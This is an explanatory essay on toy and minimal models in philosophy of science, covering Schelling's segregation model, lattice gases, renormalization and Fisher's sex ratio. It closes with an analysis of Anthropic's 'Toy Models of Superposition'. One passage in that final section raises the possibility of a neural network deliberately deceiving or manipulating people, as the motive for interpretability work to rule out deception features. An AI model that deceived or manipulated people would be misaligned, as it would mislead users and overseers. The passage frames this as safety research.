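# Toy and Minimal Models in Science and in AI Safety Research

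## What toy models are and what they help scientists understand

A toy model is an extremely simple and strongly idealized model of some phenomenon. Physicists, ecologists and economists use toy models, as do some AI safety researchers, who train neural networks small enough to study in detail, hoping to learn about networks too large to study this way. Every toy model misrepresents its subject in many ways, as its makers know, so philosophers of science disagree about whether such a model can show that something could happen, how it actually happens, or why many different systems behave alike.

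Much of the argument about toy models concerns a model of racial segregation in cities that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of agent start in random positions on a grid of squares. An agent moves to an empty square if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, so an agent with eight neighbours stays where it is even if only three are of its own kind and five are of the other. Each move changes the neighbourhoods that the agent leaves and joins, which can push other agents below their threshold and make them move too. After a few rounds, the two kinds occupy separate blocks of the grid. Schelling concluded that a city can segregate even if its residents hold no strongly racist attitudes and would rather live somewhere mixed. The threshold differs between retellings. The philosopher Ylwa Sjölin Wirling puts it at one third in *Is credibility a guide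 to possibility?*, while Schelling's original threshold was one half, according to *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*.

No real city works like this. The people of Chicago didn't start out in random positions, moving costs money, and income and education affect where people live. So how can anyone learn about Chicago from the model?

The *target* of a model is the real system or phenomenon the modeller wants to learn about. Schelling's target is segregation in general, a pattern found in both Chicago and Detroit. An *idealization* is an assumption in the model that the modeller knows to be false of the target. Some idealizations leave something out, as when Schelling gives his agents no incomes or a physicist's pendulum has no colour. Others distort the target, as when Schelling's agents know the colour of every neighbour, economists assume perfectly rational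 buyers, or physicists let the number of molecules in a gas go to infinity. *De-idealization* means replacing an idealization with a more realistic assumption to see what changes.

### Models with a theory behind them and models without one

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, ask why anyone should think toy models are more than "mathematized science fiction". They call a model a toy model if it is strongly idealized, represents very few of the factors at work, and refers to a target phenomenon. They draw no sharp boundary, because simplicity and idealization both come in degrees. The two also vary independently, so a complex model can still be strongly idealized. Their answer to the question depends on whether the model is based on a well-confirmed theory.

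A physicist can model the Earth's orbit using only the Sun, the Earth and the gravity between them, ignoring the Moon, the other planets and all other bodies. Newton's laws then imply that the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This model is a toy in the same sense as Schelling's grid, but it is also a model of Newtonian mechanics, meaning a structure in which the laws of that theory hold. Physicists have abundant independent evidence for the theory within its domain. Reutlinger and colleagues call such a model an *embedded* toy model.

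Schelling's model and the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall, are *autonomous*, meaning that they have no well-confirmed general theory behind them. A third example comes from econophysics, the study of economies with tools from statistical physics. In the model that Drăgulescu and Yakovenko published in 2000, agents have money but no preferences, expectations or plans. At each step, two agents chosen at random pool their money, *a* and *b*. A random number ε between 0 and 1 then fixes the split, so that one agent leaves with ε(*a* + *b*) and the other with (1 − ε)(*a* + *b*). If they bring 30 and 70 units and ε is 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. The total never changes. After many exchanges in a large population, the distribution of money shares important qualitative features with the income distributions of real economies. The mathematics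 copies that of gas molecules exchanging energy in collisions, but statistical mechanics is not a confirmed theory of trade, so the evidence for it in physics does not support the model.

Autonomous models vary. One of them, the MIT bag model, treats a hadron, a particle made of quarks, as a hard sphere in which the quarks move freely. Physicists took its central idea from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks, but it is not a model of that theory. Reutlinger and colleagues set such cases aside.

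### Explaining and grasping

Their account of understanding, the "refined simple view", adapts a proposal by the philosopher Michael Strevens. It holds that a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model exactly when the model explains the phenomenon and the scientist grasps the model. They leave it to cognitive science to determine what grasping is. It may be the ability to picture how the target behaves, or to keep a working version of the model in mind. Grasping also depends on the discipline, since a model that helps an ecologist understand something may not help a physicist.

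Simplicity is valuable because scientists need to be able to grasp a model, and realism can make that harder. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm in the 1990s with 87,924 agents, whose ages, marital status and work histories he drew from demographic data. The model is far closer to its target than Schelling's grid is to Chicago, but Reutlinger and colleagues judge that it is too complicated for anyone to grasp and so fails one of the two conditions for understanding.

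The other condition is that the model explain the phenomenon, which it can do in two ways. A *how-actually explanation* gives the factors that actually produce the phenomenon, and its explanatory assumptions must be at least approximately true. A *how-possibly explanation* gives factors that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they do. Grasping either kind of explanation gives a scientist the corresponding kind of understanding, how-actually or how-possibly.

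Defenders of idealization argue that toy models can explain how things actually are, although idealizations are false, because a false assumption can be a way of expressing something true. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that the defenders' three main ways of showing this can all fail when the model is not based on a theory.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin treated an idealization as a convenience that one can later remove. A physicist can leave Jupiter out of an orbit calculation to simplify it, then use Newtonian mechanics to add Jupiter back. The corrected orbit is close to the original ellipse, so the two-body model was approximately true. Modellers have no comparable theory for adding mortgages or school districts to Schelling's grid. Without such a theory, they can still adjust a model to fit data. For example, a later version of the money-exchange model lets agents save part of their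 money and stake only the rest, and it fits income data better than the original. But the better fit suggests that the assumption they replaced had mattered.

That is awkward for Strevens's own defence of idealization, in which leaving a factor out correctly indicates that it makes no difference. He makes a good case for this in the physics of ideal gases. For the defence to apply to Schelling's model, income, education and people's ignorance about their neighbours would all have to be irrelevant to segregation, and we can't assume that without further argument.

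A less demanding defence, developed by Nancy Cartwright and Andreas Hüttemann, treats the model as describing the target's dispositions, meaning what it would do if nothing interfered. A feather does not fall as the simple law of free fall predicts, but gravity still acts on it, and physicists know how to combine gravity with air resistance to work out how it will fall. The defence depends on knowing how to combine influences in this way. Nobody has laws for combining a mild preference about neighbours with differences in income, so nobody can use a model of the preference alone to work out what happens in a city where both are present.

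Reutlinger and colleagues conclude from this only that some autonomous toy models, including Schelling's, do not give how-actually understanding. They admit that someone might yet improve the defences. Embedding a model in a theory is also not enough by itself, because the theory has to justify the model's particular idealizations.

One could try to defend the claim of irrelevance by varying Schelling's assumptions and checking that segregation persists, but one such test weakens this defence more than it helps. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg, 2012) studied agents who prefer to be in the *minority* and found that they too tend to end up segregated, as long as they care about the make-up of their wider community. Segregation is evidently easy to produce, but the process behind this result was quite different from Schelling's. If several motives and processes lead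 to the same pattern, then finding the pattern in Detroit is poor evidence for any one of them.

### What a possible explanation is good for

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who have one of the most influential accounts of scientific understanding, dismiss how-possibly understanding as "mere intelligibility", which astrology also provides. Reutlinger and colleagues think this dismissal is far too hasty, and list three uses for how-possibly understanding.

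The *modal* use concerns what can or must be the case. If people believe that segregation must result from racism, showing one way it could arise without racism refutes them, even if no real city became segregated that way. This seems to be the best answer to the comparison with astrology, because the argument needs only a possibility. The *heuristic* use is as a starting point for better models, as the money-exchange model was for the version with savings. The *pedagogical* use is teaching. A student who works through the two-body orbit learns to calculate with Newtonian mechanics, and will later apply the same theory to harder problems. A student of Schelling's grid has no such theory to learn, but acquires a tool for the modal and heuristic uses.

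### Do toy models represent anything?

The philosopher James Nguyen thinks there isn't much of a puzzle. He argues in *It's Not a Game* (2019) that it arises from assuming a model must resemble its target to represent it accurately. He holds that accuracy depends on a key for turning facts about the model into claims about the target. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary print does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it.

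The philosopher Emily Sullivan explains in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that the key makes two changes for toy models. It turns what is inevitable in the model into something the target is susceptible to, and it turns a specific fact about the model into a looser claim about the world. Segregation is almost certain on Schelling's board, but the corresponding claim about a real city is only that weak preferences about the race of one's neighbours make it susceptible to segregation. That can be true even of a city where other forces outweigh the tendency. Nguyen concludes that toy models are accurate but imprecise, having traded precision for generality, and he finds it plausible that Schelling's model gives a how-actually explanation.

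Nguyen is right that the weaker claim needs no laws for combining causes, but it may not explain segregation in an actual city. A smoker is susceptible to lung cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour may have come from asbestos. Likewise, if discrimination by landlords and lenders would have divided Chicago anyway, the city's susceptibility to segregation is real but may have had little to do with the result. So one can accept Nguyen's view of representation and still agree with Reutlinger and colleagues that Schelling explained only how segregation is possible.

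Joshua Luczak argues instead that toy models can be useful without representing anything. His main example is the Kac ring, a circle of sites that each hold a black or a white ball, with marks on some of the links between sites. At each time step, every ball moves one site around the ring and changes colour if it crosses a mark. If all the balls start black in a large ring with scattered marks, the colours soon even out, much as a gas spreads through a room. Yet the rule is reversible, and after two full turns every ball is back where it began with its original colour. Physicists use the ring to think about how behaviour that looks irreversible can come from reversible laws, without treating it as a description of a real gas. In *Talk about toy models* (2017), Luczak distinguishes toy models from approximations and idealizations on the grounds that toy models need not represent anything.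 *Toys as tools for good science* (2023) connects whether a model represents something with the intentions of the person using it.

This disagreement is partly about words, since Reutlinger and colleagues include reference to a target in their definition. Models can be used for teaching and exploration without a target, but Schelling's refutation of the belief that segregation requires racism is harder to sustain without one. Unless the tokens stand for residents and the board for a city, however loosely, the result concerns only tokens on a board, and someone who holds that belief can ignore it.

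### Can a model with no link to the world teach anything?

Till Grüne-Yanoff and Roberto Fumagalli have argued for years over how little a model can have in common with the world and still teach us about it. The extreme case is what they call a minimal model, one that resembles nothing real, obeys no natural laws and isolates no real factors. (Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use the same term for something else.)

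In *Appraising Non-Representational Models*, Grüne-Yanoff says that we learn from a model if it justifies a change in our confidence in some hypothesis about the world. He argues that a model can do this without representing anything actual, as long as its starting conditions and process are credible as possibilities. Before Schelling's model, many people thought racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation. The model gave anyone confident in that view a reason to be less confident, and an official trying to reduce segregation might choose different policies as a result.

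Grüne-Yanoff makes the same case for a more fanciful model, in which Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein put agents on a grid of 51 by 51 cells to find and eat sugar, which then grows back. The agents began in a cluster in the southwest and moved northeast in waves, although no single agent could move in that direction. Axtell and Epstein had not expected this, and they did not claim to represent any actual migration. In his view, they still learned something about the world, namely that a search for food can be enough to produce waves of migration.

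Fumagalli objects that defenders of this view never say which properties of a minimal model we learn from. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) he argues that we cannot learn about a real target from such a model unless we supplement it with information or presuppositions about that target. Schelling's model seems to support his argument. People who study cities care about it because they think real residents dislike being in a small minority and sometimes move because of it. Grüne-Yanoff himself counts this preference as the one actual condition in the model, and notes that Schelling supported it with examples from restaurants, clubs and classrooms. But Grüne-Yanoff would not regard this concession as damaging, because on his account models only help people work out the consequences of what they already believe, and an ideal reasoner would not need them.

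The argument then depends on the model's credibility, and Sjölin Wirling doubts that credibility is enough. Grüne-Yanoff and the economist Robert Sugden compare a credible model to a credible novel, whose events are coherent. Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* is also coherent, but its plot depends on people who foresee crimes, which may require causes that come after their effects. Coherence is evidence of possibility only for someone whose background knowledge rules out the impossible cases. The knowledge needed depends on the kind of possibility at issue. Knowing the laws of physics does not help with Schelling's model, since it is implausible that he was trying to show that segregation without racism is *physically* possible. Sjölin Wirling finds no account in the literature of what the right knowledge is or how modellers acquire it.

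She and Grüne-Yanoff have since argued that the dispute comes from confusing possibilities that our knowledge does not rule out with possibilities that the world itself allows. They say separating the two shows that minimal models do justify claims about what the world allows. Fumagalli, in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, denies that a minimal model can do this by itself. But he grants that models which are merely highly idealized may give knowledge of real possibilities, and he recommends giving up the strictest definitions of "minimal". The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schelling's model is not minimal in the strict sense, and both sides can agree that what we learn from it depends partly on our beliefs about real people.

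Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of outside evidence connecting a model to its target. While link uncertainty is high, the model offers only a how-possibly explanation, however well scientists understand its workings. Newtonian mechanics already supplies most of this evidence for a model of the Earth's orbit, but researchers using Schelling's grid have to collect it in cities.

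## Minimal models: explaining by showing which details do not matter

Reutlinger and colleagues argue that Strevens's defence of idealization fails for Schelling's model because we cannot just assume that income, education and the other missing factors are irrelevant. In parts of physics, no such assumption is needed because a mathematical procedure shows which details of a system affect its large-scale behaviour. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) base an account of explanation on such demonstrations. They call the models that rely on them *minimal models*, a term philosophers use in at least three senses.

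For Strevens and Michael Weisberg, a minimal model contains only the factors that made a difference to the phenomenon. Weisberg defends this view in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) with the example of Boyle's law, which Rice (2018) quotes at length in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. The law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and physicists often derive it by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as if they didn't. Weisberg reads the false assumption as a claim that collisions make no difference, and thinks the rest of the model gets the important causes right.

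Grüne-Yanoff's minimal models, such as the model of agents gathering sugar on a grid, have no established link to the world, so he and Fumagalli disagree about whether anyone can learn from them.

Batterman and Rice use "minimal model" to mean a caricature whose differences from real systems can be shown not to matter. They take the idea from the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, who recommended starting with the model that "most economically caricatures the essential physics". Such a model can misrepresent even the important causes, so it need not be minimal in Weisberg's sense. It also has a demonstrated link to real systems, which Grüne-Yanoff's models lack.

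### A fluid made of hopping particles

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid. Its particles sit on the points of a hexagonal grid, and each has an arrow showing which of six directions it will move in. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999), in *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, compare the model to a square dance with two calls. At the first call, every particle moves one step along its arrow. At the second, particles at the same point all turn by 60 degrees if their arrows cancel out. For example, two particles that meet head-on both turn and leave in opposite directions along a new line. Neither step changes the number of particles or their total momentum. The computer repeats the two steps thousands of times with thousands of particles, then averages the motion over small regions.

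The averaged motion looks like that of a real fluid. When water flows smoothly through a pipe, its speed across the pipe follows a parabola, highest at the centre and hardly moving at all at the walls. In 1989 Leo Kadanoff, Guy McNamara and Gianluigi Zanetti found that the lattice gas reproduces this profile. Kadanoff's *On two levels* (1986) had already compared a simulated flow past a cylinder with a photograph of smoke flowing past one in a wind tunnel, and the swirls behind the two cylinders were qualitatively similar.

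Real fluids are quite different from the model at small scales. As Rice points out, they aren't made of point particles, and their molecules don't move along a grid or interact according to the model's rule.

The shape of the grid does matter, however. An earlier model used a square grid, and *Lattice gases and conformal maps*, a post on a mathematics blog, notes that its whirlpools come out square. On the hexagonal grid they are round. The grid affects the averaged flow through sums of products of at most four velocity components, and six directions are enough to make these sums the same at every angle. For example, if we measure the angles between any chosen direction and the grid's six directions, the fourth powers of their cosines always add up to 9/4. With the four directions of a square grid, the total varies between 1 and 2, so the simulated fluid flows differently along the grid lines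 than it does diagonally.

### Batterman and Rice's argument

Batterman and Rice start from the fact that physicists use this caricature to explain how real fluids flow. Most philosophers would explain its success by appealing to what Batterman and Rice call a *common features* view, which holds that a model explains because it accurately represents the relevant features of its target. Those features may be causes, mechanisms or mathematical structure, so the label covers many theories, including Strevens's.

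The lattice gas does share some features with real fluids. Particles affect only their neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and the fluid behaves the same in every direction (symmetry). Batterman and Rice accept this, but they deny that listing the features is enough to explain the flow, because three questions remain:

1. Why are these features necessary for the phenomenon?
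2. Why are the other details, which the model omits or gets wrong, irrelevant to it?
3. Why do very different fluids have these features in common?

They hold that a model of this kind explains only if someone can answer these questions, and that showing which details are irrelevant answers all three. They conclude that the model's explanatory power comes from this demonstration rather than from the few respects in which the model may be accurate.

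### How renormalization sorts systems into classes

The demonstration uses *renormalization*, a procedure of repeated averaging and rescaling. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (Povich, 2016) describes Kadanoff's version, which treats a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows pointing up or down. The procedure groups the arrows into blocks of four and replaces each block with a single arrow pointing the way most of the four pointed, choosing at random if there is a tie. The new grid has a quarter as many arrows, spaced further apart, so the procedure shrinks it to the original spacing and repeats. Near the temperature at which the magnet loses its magnetism, arrows far apart are strongly correlated, and averaging discards the details of individual arrows while preserving the behaviour of the whole.

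Physicists can apply the same transformation repeatedly to the descriptions of many systems, real and imaginary. A description that no longer changes has reached a *fixed point*, and all the systems that reach the same fixed point form a *universality class*. The transformation removes the details in which these systems differ, which is how Batterman and Rice explain why those details are irrelevant. The behaviour requires the features that remain, and every member of the class has them because systems without them do not reach the same fixed point. For fluids that flow like water, and for the lattice gas, these features are locality, conservation and symmetry.

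Adding random numbers is a simpler case of the same kind. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) notes that Batterman has connected renormalization with probability theory, but the calculation below is a new illustration.

If we add two independent copies of a random variable with mean 0 and variance 1 and divide the sum by √2, the result also has mean 0 and variance 1. We can then repeat this step on each new result. The *excess kurtosis* of a distribution measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of the normal curve, whose excess kurtosis is 0. For a variable with variance 1, excess kurtosis equals a quantity called the fourth cumulant. Adding two independent copies doubles the fourth cumulant, and dividing the sum by √2 divides it by (√2)⁴ = 4, so each round halves the excess kurtosis.

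| Starting distribution | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | about −0.001 |
| Exponential (for example, the wait for a radioactive decay) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | about 0.006 |

Like kurtosis, the other aspects of a distribution's shape vanish. Each round multiplies the *n*th cumulant by 2^(1 − *n*/2), which leaves the variance (*n* = 2) unchanged and shrinks every higher cumulant. Both distributions therefore approach the normal curve, which is the fixed point. The calculation also shows why the starting shape is irrelevant by giving the rate at which each difference shrinks.

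Sums of Cauchy variables never approach the normal curve. The Cauchy distribution is also a symmetrical bell, but its tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance, so we cannot standardize it. Adding two independent Cauchy variables and dividing by √2 gives another Cauchy variable that is √2 times as wide, and repeating this widens it further. Two curves can therefore look similar but belong to different classes.

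A minimal model in the right universality class can be very precise. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023), a physicist's account of renormalization, gives the example of the change from smooth to turbulent flow in certain fluids, which minimal models predict with quantitative accuracy. Schelling's model has no comparable precision, and even Nguyen, who calls toy models accurate, thinks they are imprecise.

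Rice argues that renormalization is also a problem for Strevens and Weisberg. In many cases, physicists can apply it only by assuming that a system has infinitely many particles. Real systems have finitely many, and he thinks the assumption distorts the process that produces a phase transition, such as a liquid turning into a gas. If so, the assumption is not just a harmless falsehood about something irrelevant. Physicists also can't replace it with a realistic number and keep the result, since the equations for a finite number of particles contain no perfectly sharp transition. Strevens could reply that real transitions only need to be very nearly sharp, just as the sums in the table are very nearly normal after ten rounds.

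### Fisher's sex-ratio model

Batterman and Rice extend their account to biology with a model that R. A. Fisher published in 1930 to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons have more grandchildren than average, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same happens in reverse if females are scarce. The population therefore settles at one to one, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, it settles at one son for every two daughters, since selection equalizes the total resources that parents put into each sex.

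Batterman and Rice treat the populations with equal numbers of males and females as a universality class. Its members share "linear substitution cost", which Povich explains as meaning that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise on average. Sheep and mule deer meet this condition, but bees don't.

The demonstration that details don't matter is weaker here than in physics. Fisher's argument shows that many differences between sheep and deer don't matter, because it works without mentioning them. But nobody has averaged and rescaled animal populations to reach a fixed point. Some other mathematical method would have to show that the details are irrelevant, and Povich observes that Batterman and Rice don't say what it might be.

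This gap matters because Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that where brothers compete mainly with one another, as in some parasitic wasps, mothers do better by having many more daughters than sons. Batterman and Rice count mating strategies among the differences between species that the model can ignore, yet this difference changes the result. In the example of random sums, we can exclude Cauchy variables in advance because they don't meet the requirement of finite variance. Fisher's model may have better support from Darwinian evolutionary theory, in which Reutlinger and colleagues suggest it is embedded.

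Others have applied the account to economics. Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017), in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena*, argue that a model that treats stock-market crashes like phase transitions is minimal in Batterman and Rice's sense, and Rice (2022), in *Leveraging Distortions*, agrees. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff were more cautious. They observed that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks because large and small scales are separate in nature, but warned that "we might not be so lucky" in biology or economics.

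### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015), and McKenna tries to answer them in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021).

Lange first objects that explanation runs one way, while sharing a class is symmetrical. If the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should equally explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, and no scientist reasons like that. McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining, and that we need to explain why so many different systems share a pattern. The demonstration explains this, and the lattice gas is just another system with that pattern. This answers the objection, but on McKenna's reading the model by itself explains nothing, whereas Batterman and Rice set out to say what gives minimal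 models their explanatory power.

Lange also argues that the account turns into the view it was meant to replace, since reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature that all members of a class have in common. McKenna grants that it may be, but denies that this makes the account a common features view. On such a view, a model explains *because* it is accurate, and we can't learn from the shared fixed point what the model has to get right. McKenna adds that citing the fixed point doesn't help without an account of how the procedure removes irrelevant details. The random sums support this last point. Showing that every cumulant after the variance shrinks is much more informative than just saying that sums of uniform and exponential variables both approach the normal curve. But that calculation relies on the variables being independent and having finite variance, which are features they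 have in common.

Finally, Lange asks why anyone has to answer all three questions. If a fluid's symmetry explains how it flows, the explanation doesn't fail merely because it makes us wonder where the symmetry comes from. McKenna answers that we have to settle the questions first, because we can't use a caricature to explain anything until we know why it can be trusted. That is convincing for the question about irrelevant details, since someone who relies on the lattice gas needs to know that the shapes of water molecules don't matter. It is less convincing for the question of why fluids share their symmetry, since someone applying the model to water needs to know that water is symmetrical, but not why.

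### Povich's alternative

Povich reached some of the same objections independently, and adds that renormalization by itself shows only *that* details are irrelevant, not why. Similarly, the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this doesn't tell us why. Renormalization also can't explain why water has the required symmetry and some liquid crystals lack it. To explain that, one has to study the liquids themselves. The crystals' molecules are often rod-shaped, which gives the liquid a preferred direction.

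He also thinks an explanation can do without these answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. A model of a sphere explains this by having the right shape, even if we don't know why colour doesn't affect rolling or why such different things are all round. He argues that almost no explanation would succeed if it could never cite a fact that itself needs explaining.

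On Povich's own view, a model explains by accurately representing what the phenomenon depends on, which lets scientists work out what would have happened if things had been different. The dependence doesn't have to be causal. How a liquid crystal flows depends on the shape of its molecules, but Povich doubts that the shape causes the flow, since the molecules are parts of the liquid. Renormalization is then a method for finding the features that matter, and those features explain the phenomenon.

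Some of the physicists' own remarks favour Povich. Kadanoff reasoned that the equations of fluid flow essentially express the conservation of mass and momentum, so a model with the right conservation laws built in should obey those equations too. He and Goldenfeld later credited the model's success simply to each step respecting locality, conservation and symmetry, which sounds very much like a common features explanation.

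Rice conceded part of the point in his 2022 reply to critics of his book, where he says that explanations in general only have to show that certain details are irrelevant, and that showing why is a special requirement for explaining universality. Povich's distinction between showing that details are irrelevant and showing why is also less clear in physics than in his example of the cerebellum, and he admits that it seems blurry for the lattice gas. With the random sums, one short calculation shows both that the starting shape is irrelevant and why. Povich has the better account of what makes the lattice gas a good model of water, but Batterman and Rice are right that a list of shared features doesn't explain why the other details don't matter.

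### When a resemblance might be a coincidence

The dispute is about what provides the explanation, but on either view we need to know why a model works before we can claim that it helps explain anything. Suppose the lattice gas produced the right parabola and nobody knew why. McKenna asks how we could then tell that the match was more than a "helpful coincidence", or how far we could rely on it in new cases. We might still use the model to make predictions, but we couldn't claim that it explained the flow of water. Povich's view has a similar requirement, because a model of the relevant features is only as good as the evidence that they are relevant.

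Even when a result has been proved for a class of systems, applying it to a target requires evidence that the target belongs to that class. For example, the central limit theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the sum of many small changes approximately follows the normal curve. A change in a share price is a sum of many smaller changes, but Goldenfeld and Kadanoff point out that many markets have far more extreme jumps than the normal curve predicts, so the theorem's conditions don't hold there. A jump of six standard deviations has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance under the normal curve, and is more than a hundred thousand times as likely under the exponential curve that they say often fits turbulent and chaotic systems.

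## What Anthropic's toy models of superposition establish

A small neural network used to study larger ones is the same kind of thing as its target, whereas Schelling's grid is not a city and the lattice gas is not a fluid. The small and large networks may still work differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out how a network can represent more things than it seems to have room for. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models.

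A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, and each number is the output of one *neuron*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a colour or a topic. If every neuron responded to exactly one feature, researchers could list what a network represents by going through its neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models few neurons seem to have one clear meaning. A possible reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with each other as a result.

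Elhage and colleagues care about superposition because they want to be able to show that a network will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They would do this by showing that no deception feature plays a part in certain computations. The network would still have such features, since any network that models the world has to represent deception somehow. To rule out *every* deception feature, researchers need a complete list of features, and they can't get one by listing the neurons if the features are in superposition.

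### A network that compresses and restores

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues used synthetic inputs whose features they defined themselves. Each input *x* is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Features that are usually zero are called *sparse*. Many features in the world seem to be sparse too. For example, most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

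The network multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *W* to get a shorter list, *h* = *Wx*. It then computes a reconstruction of the input, ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared error, counting errors on important features more heavily.

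Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Features at right angles don't interfere, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions. In one experiment the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

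### The smallest case

A model with two equally important features and one dimension is enough to show why this happens. Each feature is active with probability *p*, and the losses are easy to calculate by hand.

The network can store the first feature and drop the second, with *W* = [1, 0]. It then restores the first perfectly, and its best output for the second is a constant, the mean *p*/2. The expected squared error is the variance of the second feature, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

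Alternatively, it can store both features in one number with *W* = [1, −1] and no bias, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Its outputs are then ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.6, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If the values are 0.6 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is too low by 0.2. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Both are active with probability *p*², so the expected error is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3.

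| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Superposition gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever *p* is below 4/7. Without the ReLU, the weights [1, −1] would turn an input of 0.6 and 0 into 0.6 and −0.6. Even with the best biases, the loss would then be exactly twice that of dropping a feature, for any *p*.

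The better arrangement switches abruptly at 4/7, although *p* changes smoothly, because the two loss curves cross there. Elhage and colleagues also found abrupt changes in trained networks when they varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of the second one. Trained networks don't match the table exactly, since they can also adjust the sizes of the weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly for a network without biases. He found that the best weights sometimes shift gradually from one arrangement to another. He also found a third arrangement when both features are dense and important, in which they point the same way and the network outputs their average for both.

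In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed geometric shapes. Pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along one dimension, groups of three or five formed triangles or pentagons in two dimensions, and groups of four formed tetrahedra in three. Points that repel one another on a sphere spread out in similar patterns. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to the toy model.

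"Toy Models of Superposition" studies neurons using a separate network, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active only one time in a thousand, every neuron responded to several. At intermediate sparsity, the network had both kinds of neuron, as real networks do.

### An existence proof and a possible explanation

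Elhage and colleagues don't use the philosophers' categories, so applying them to this paper is an inference. The experiments provide an existence proof that superposition occurs in some trained neural networks. The toy models are themselves trained neural networks, so this result doesn't depend on evidence about language models. Mathematicians already knew how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a shorter one, and the experiments show that ordinary training can find a way to do it with one matrix and a ReLU. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated some of the main experiments and got the same results.

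The toy model gives only a how-possibly explanation of why neurons in large language models respond to unrelated things, because this can also happen without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises the output of both neurons equally, and the other raises the first neuron's output and lowers the second's by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition.

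Elhage and colleagues compared their toy model with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are more common in its later layers. The toy model predicts this if later layers represent rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. That is plausible, but they had no measurements of how rare the features were. Researchers had also already proposed superposition to explain such neurons, so finding them again is weak support for it. It remained highly uncertain whether the toy model's results apply to real networks.

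The toy model is autonomous in Reutlinger and colleagues' sense because it isn't based on a well-confirmed theory of neural networks. The nearest candidate is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, which Elhage and colleagues use to estimate an upper limit on superposition in the toy model. But its theorems don't establish whether a language model's features meet their conditions, just as the central limit theorem doesn't establish whether share prices meet its conditions.

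### Which details matter

Batterman and Rice would ask why the toy model's main ingredients are necessary for superposition, why its other details are irrelevant, and why very different networks should have those ingredients.

In the smallest case, superposition works on this task because sparsity makes collisions between features rare and the ReLU removes the error when only one feature is active. This explanation depends on how training measures error. In the linear version with weights [1, −1], a feature that is active alone is reconstructed correctly, and all the error falls on the absent feature. If training ignored errors on absent features, the network would not need the ReLU.

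Elhage and colleagues suggest that different networks should share these ingredients because of the world they learn about. Images and texts have an enormous number of properties, most of them rare, so any network of limited size faces the same shortage of room. This explanation is sensible but hard to check without a list of a real network's features.

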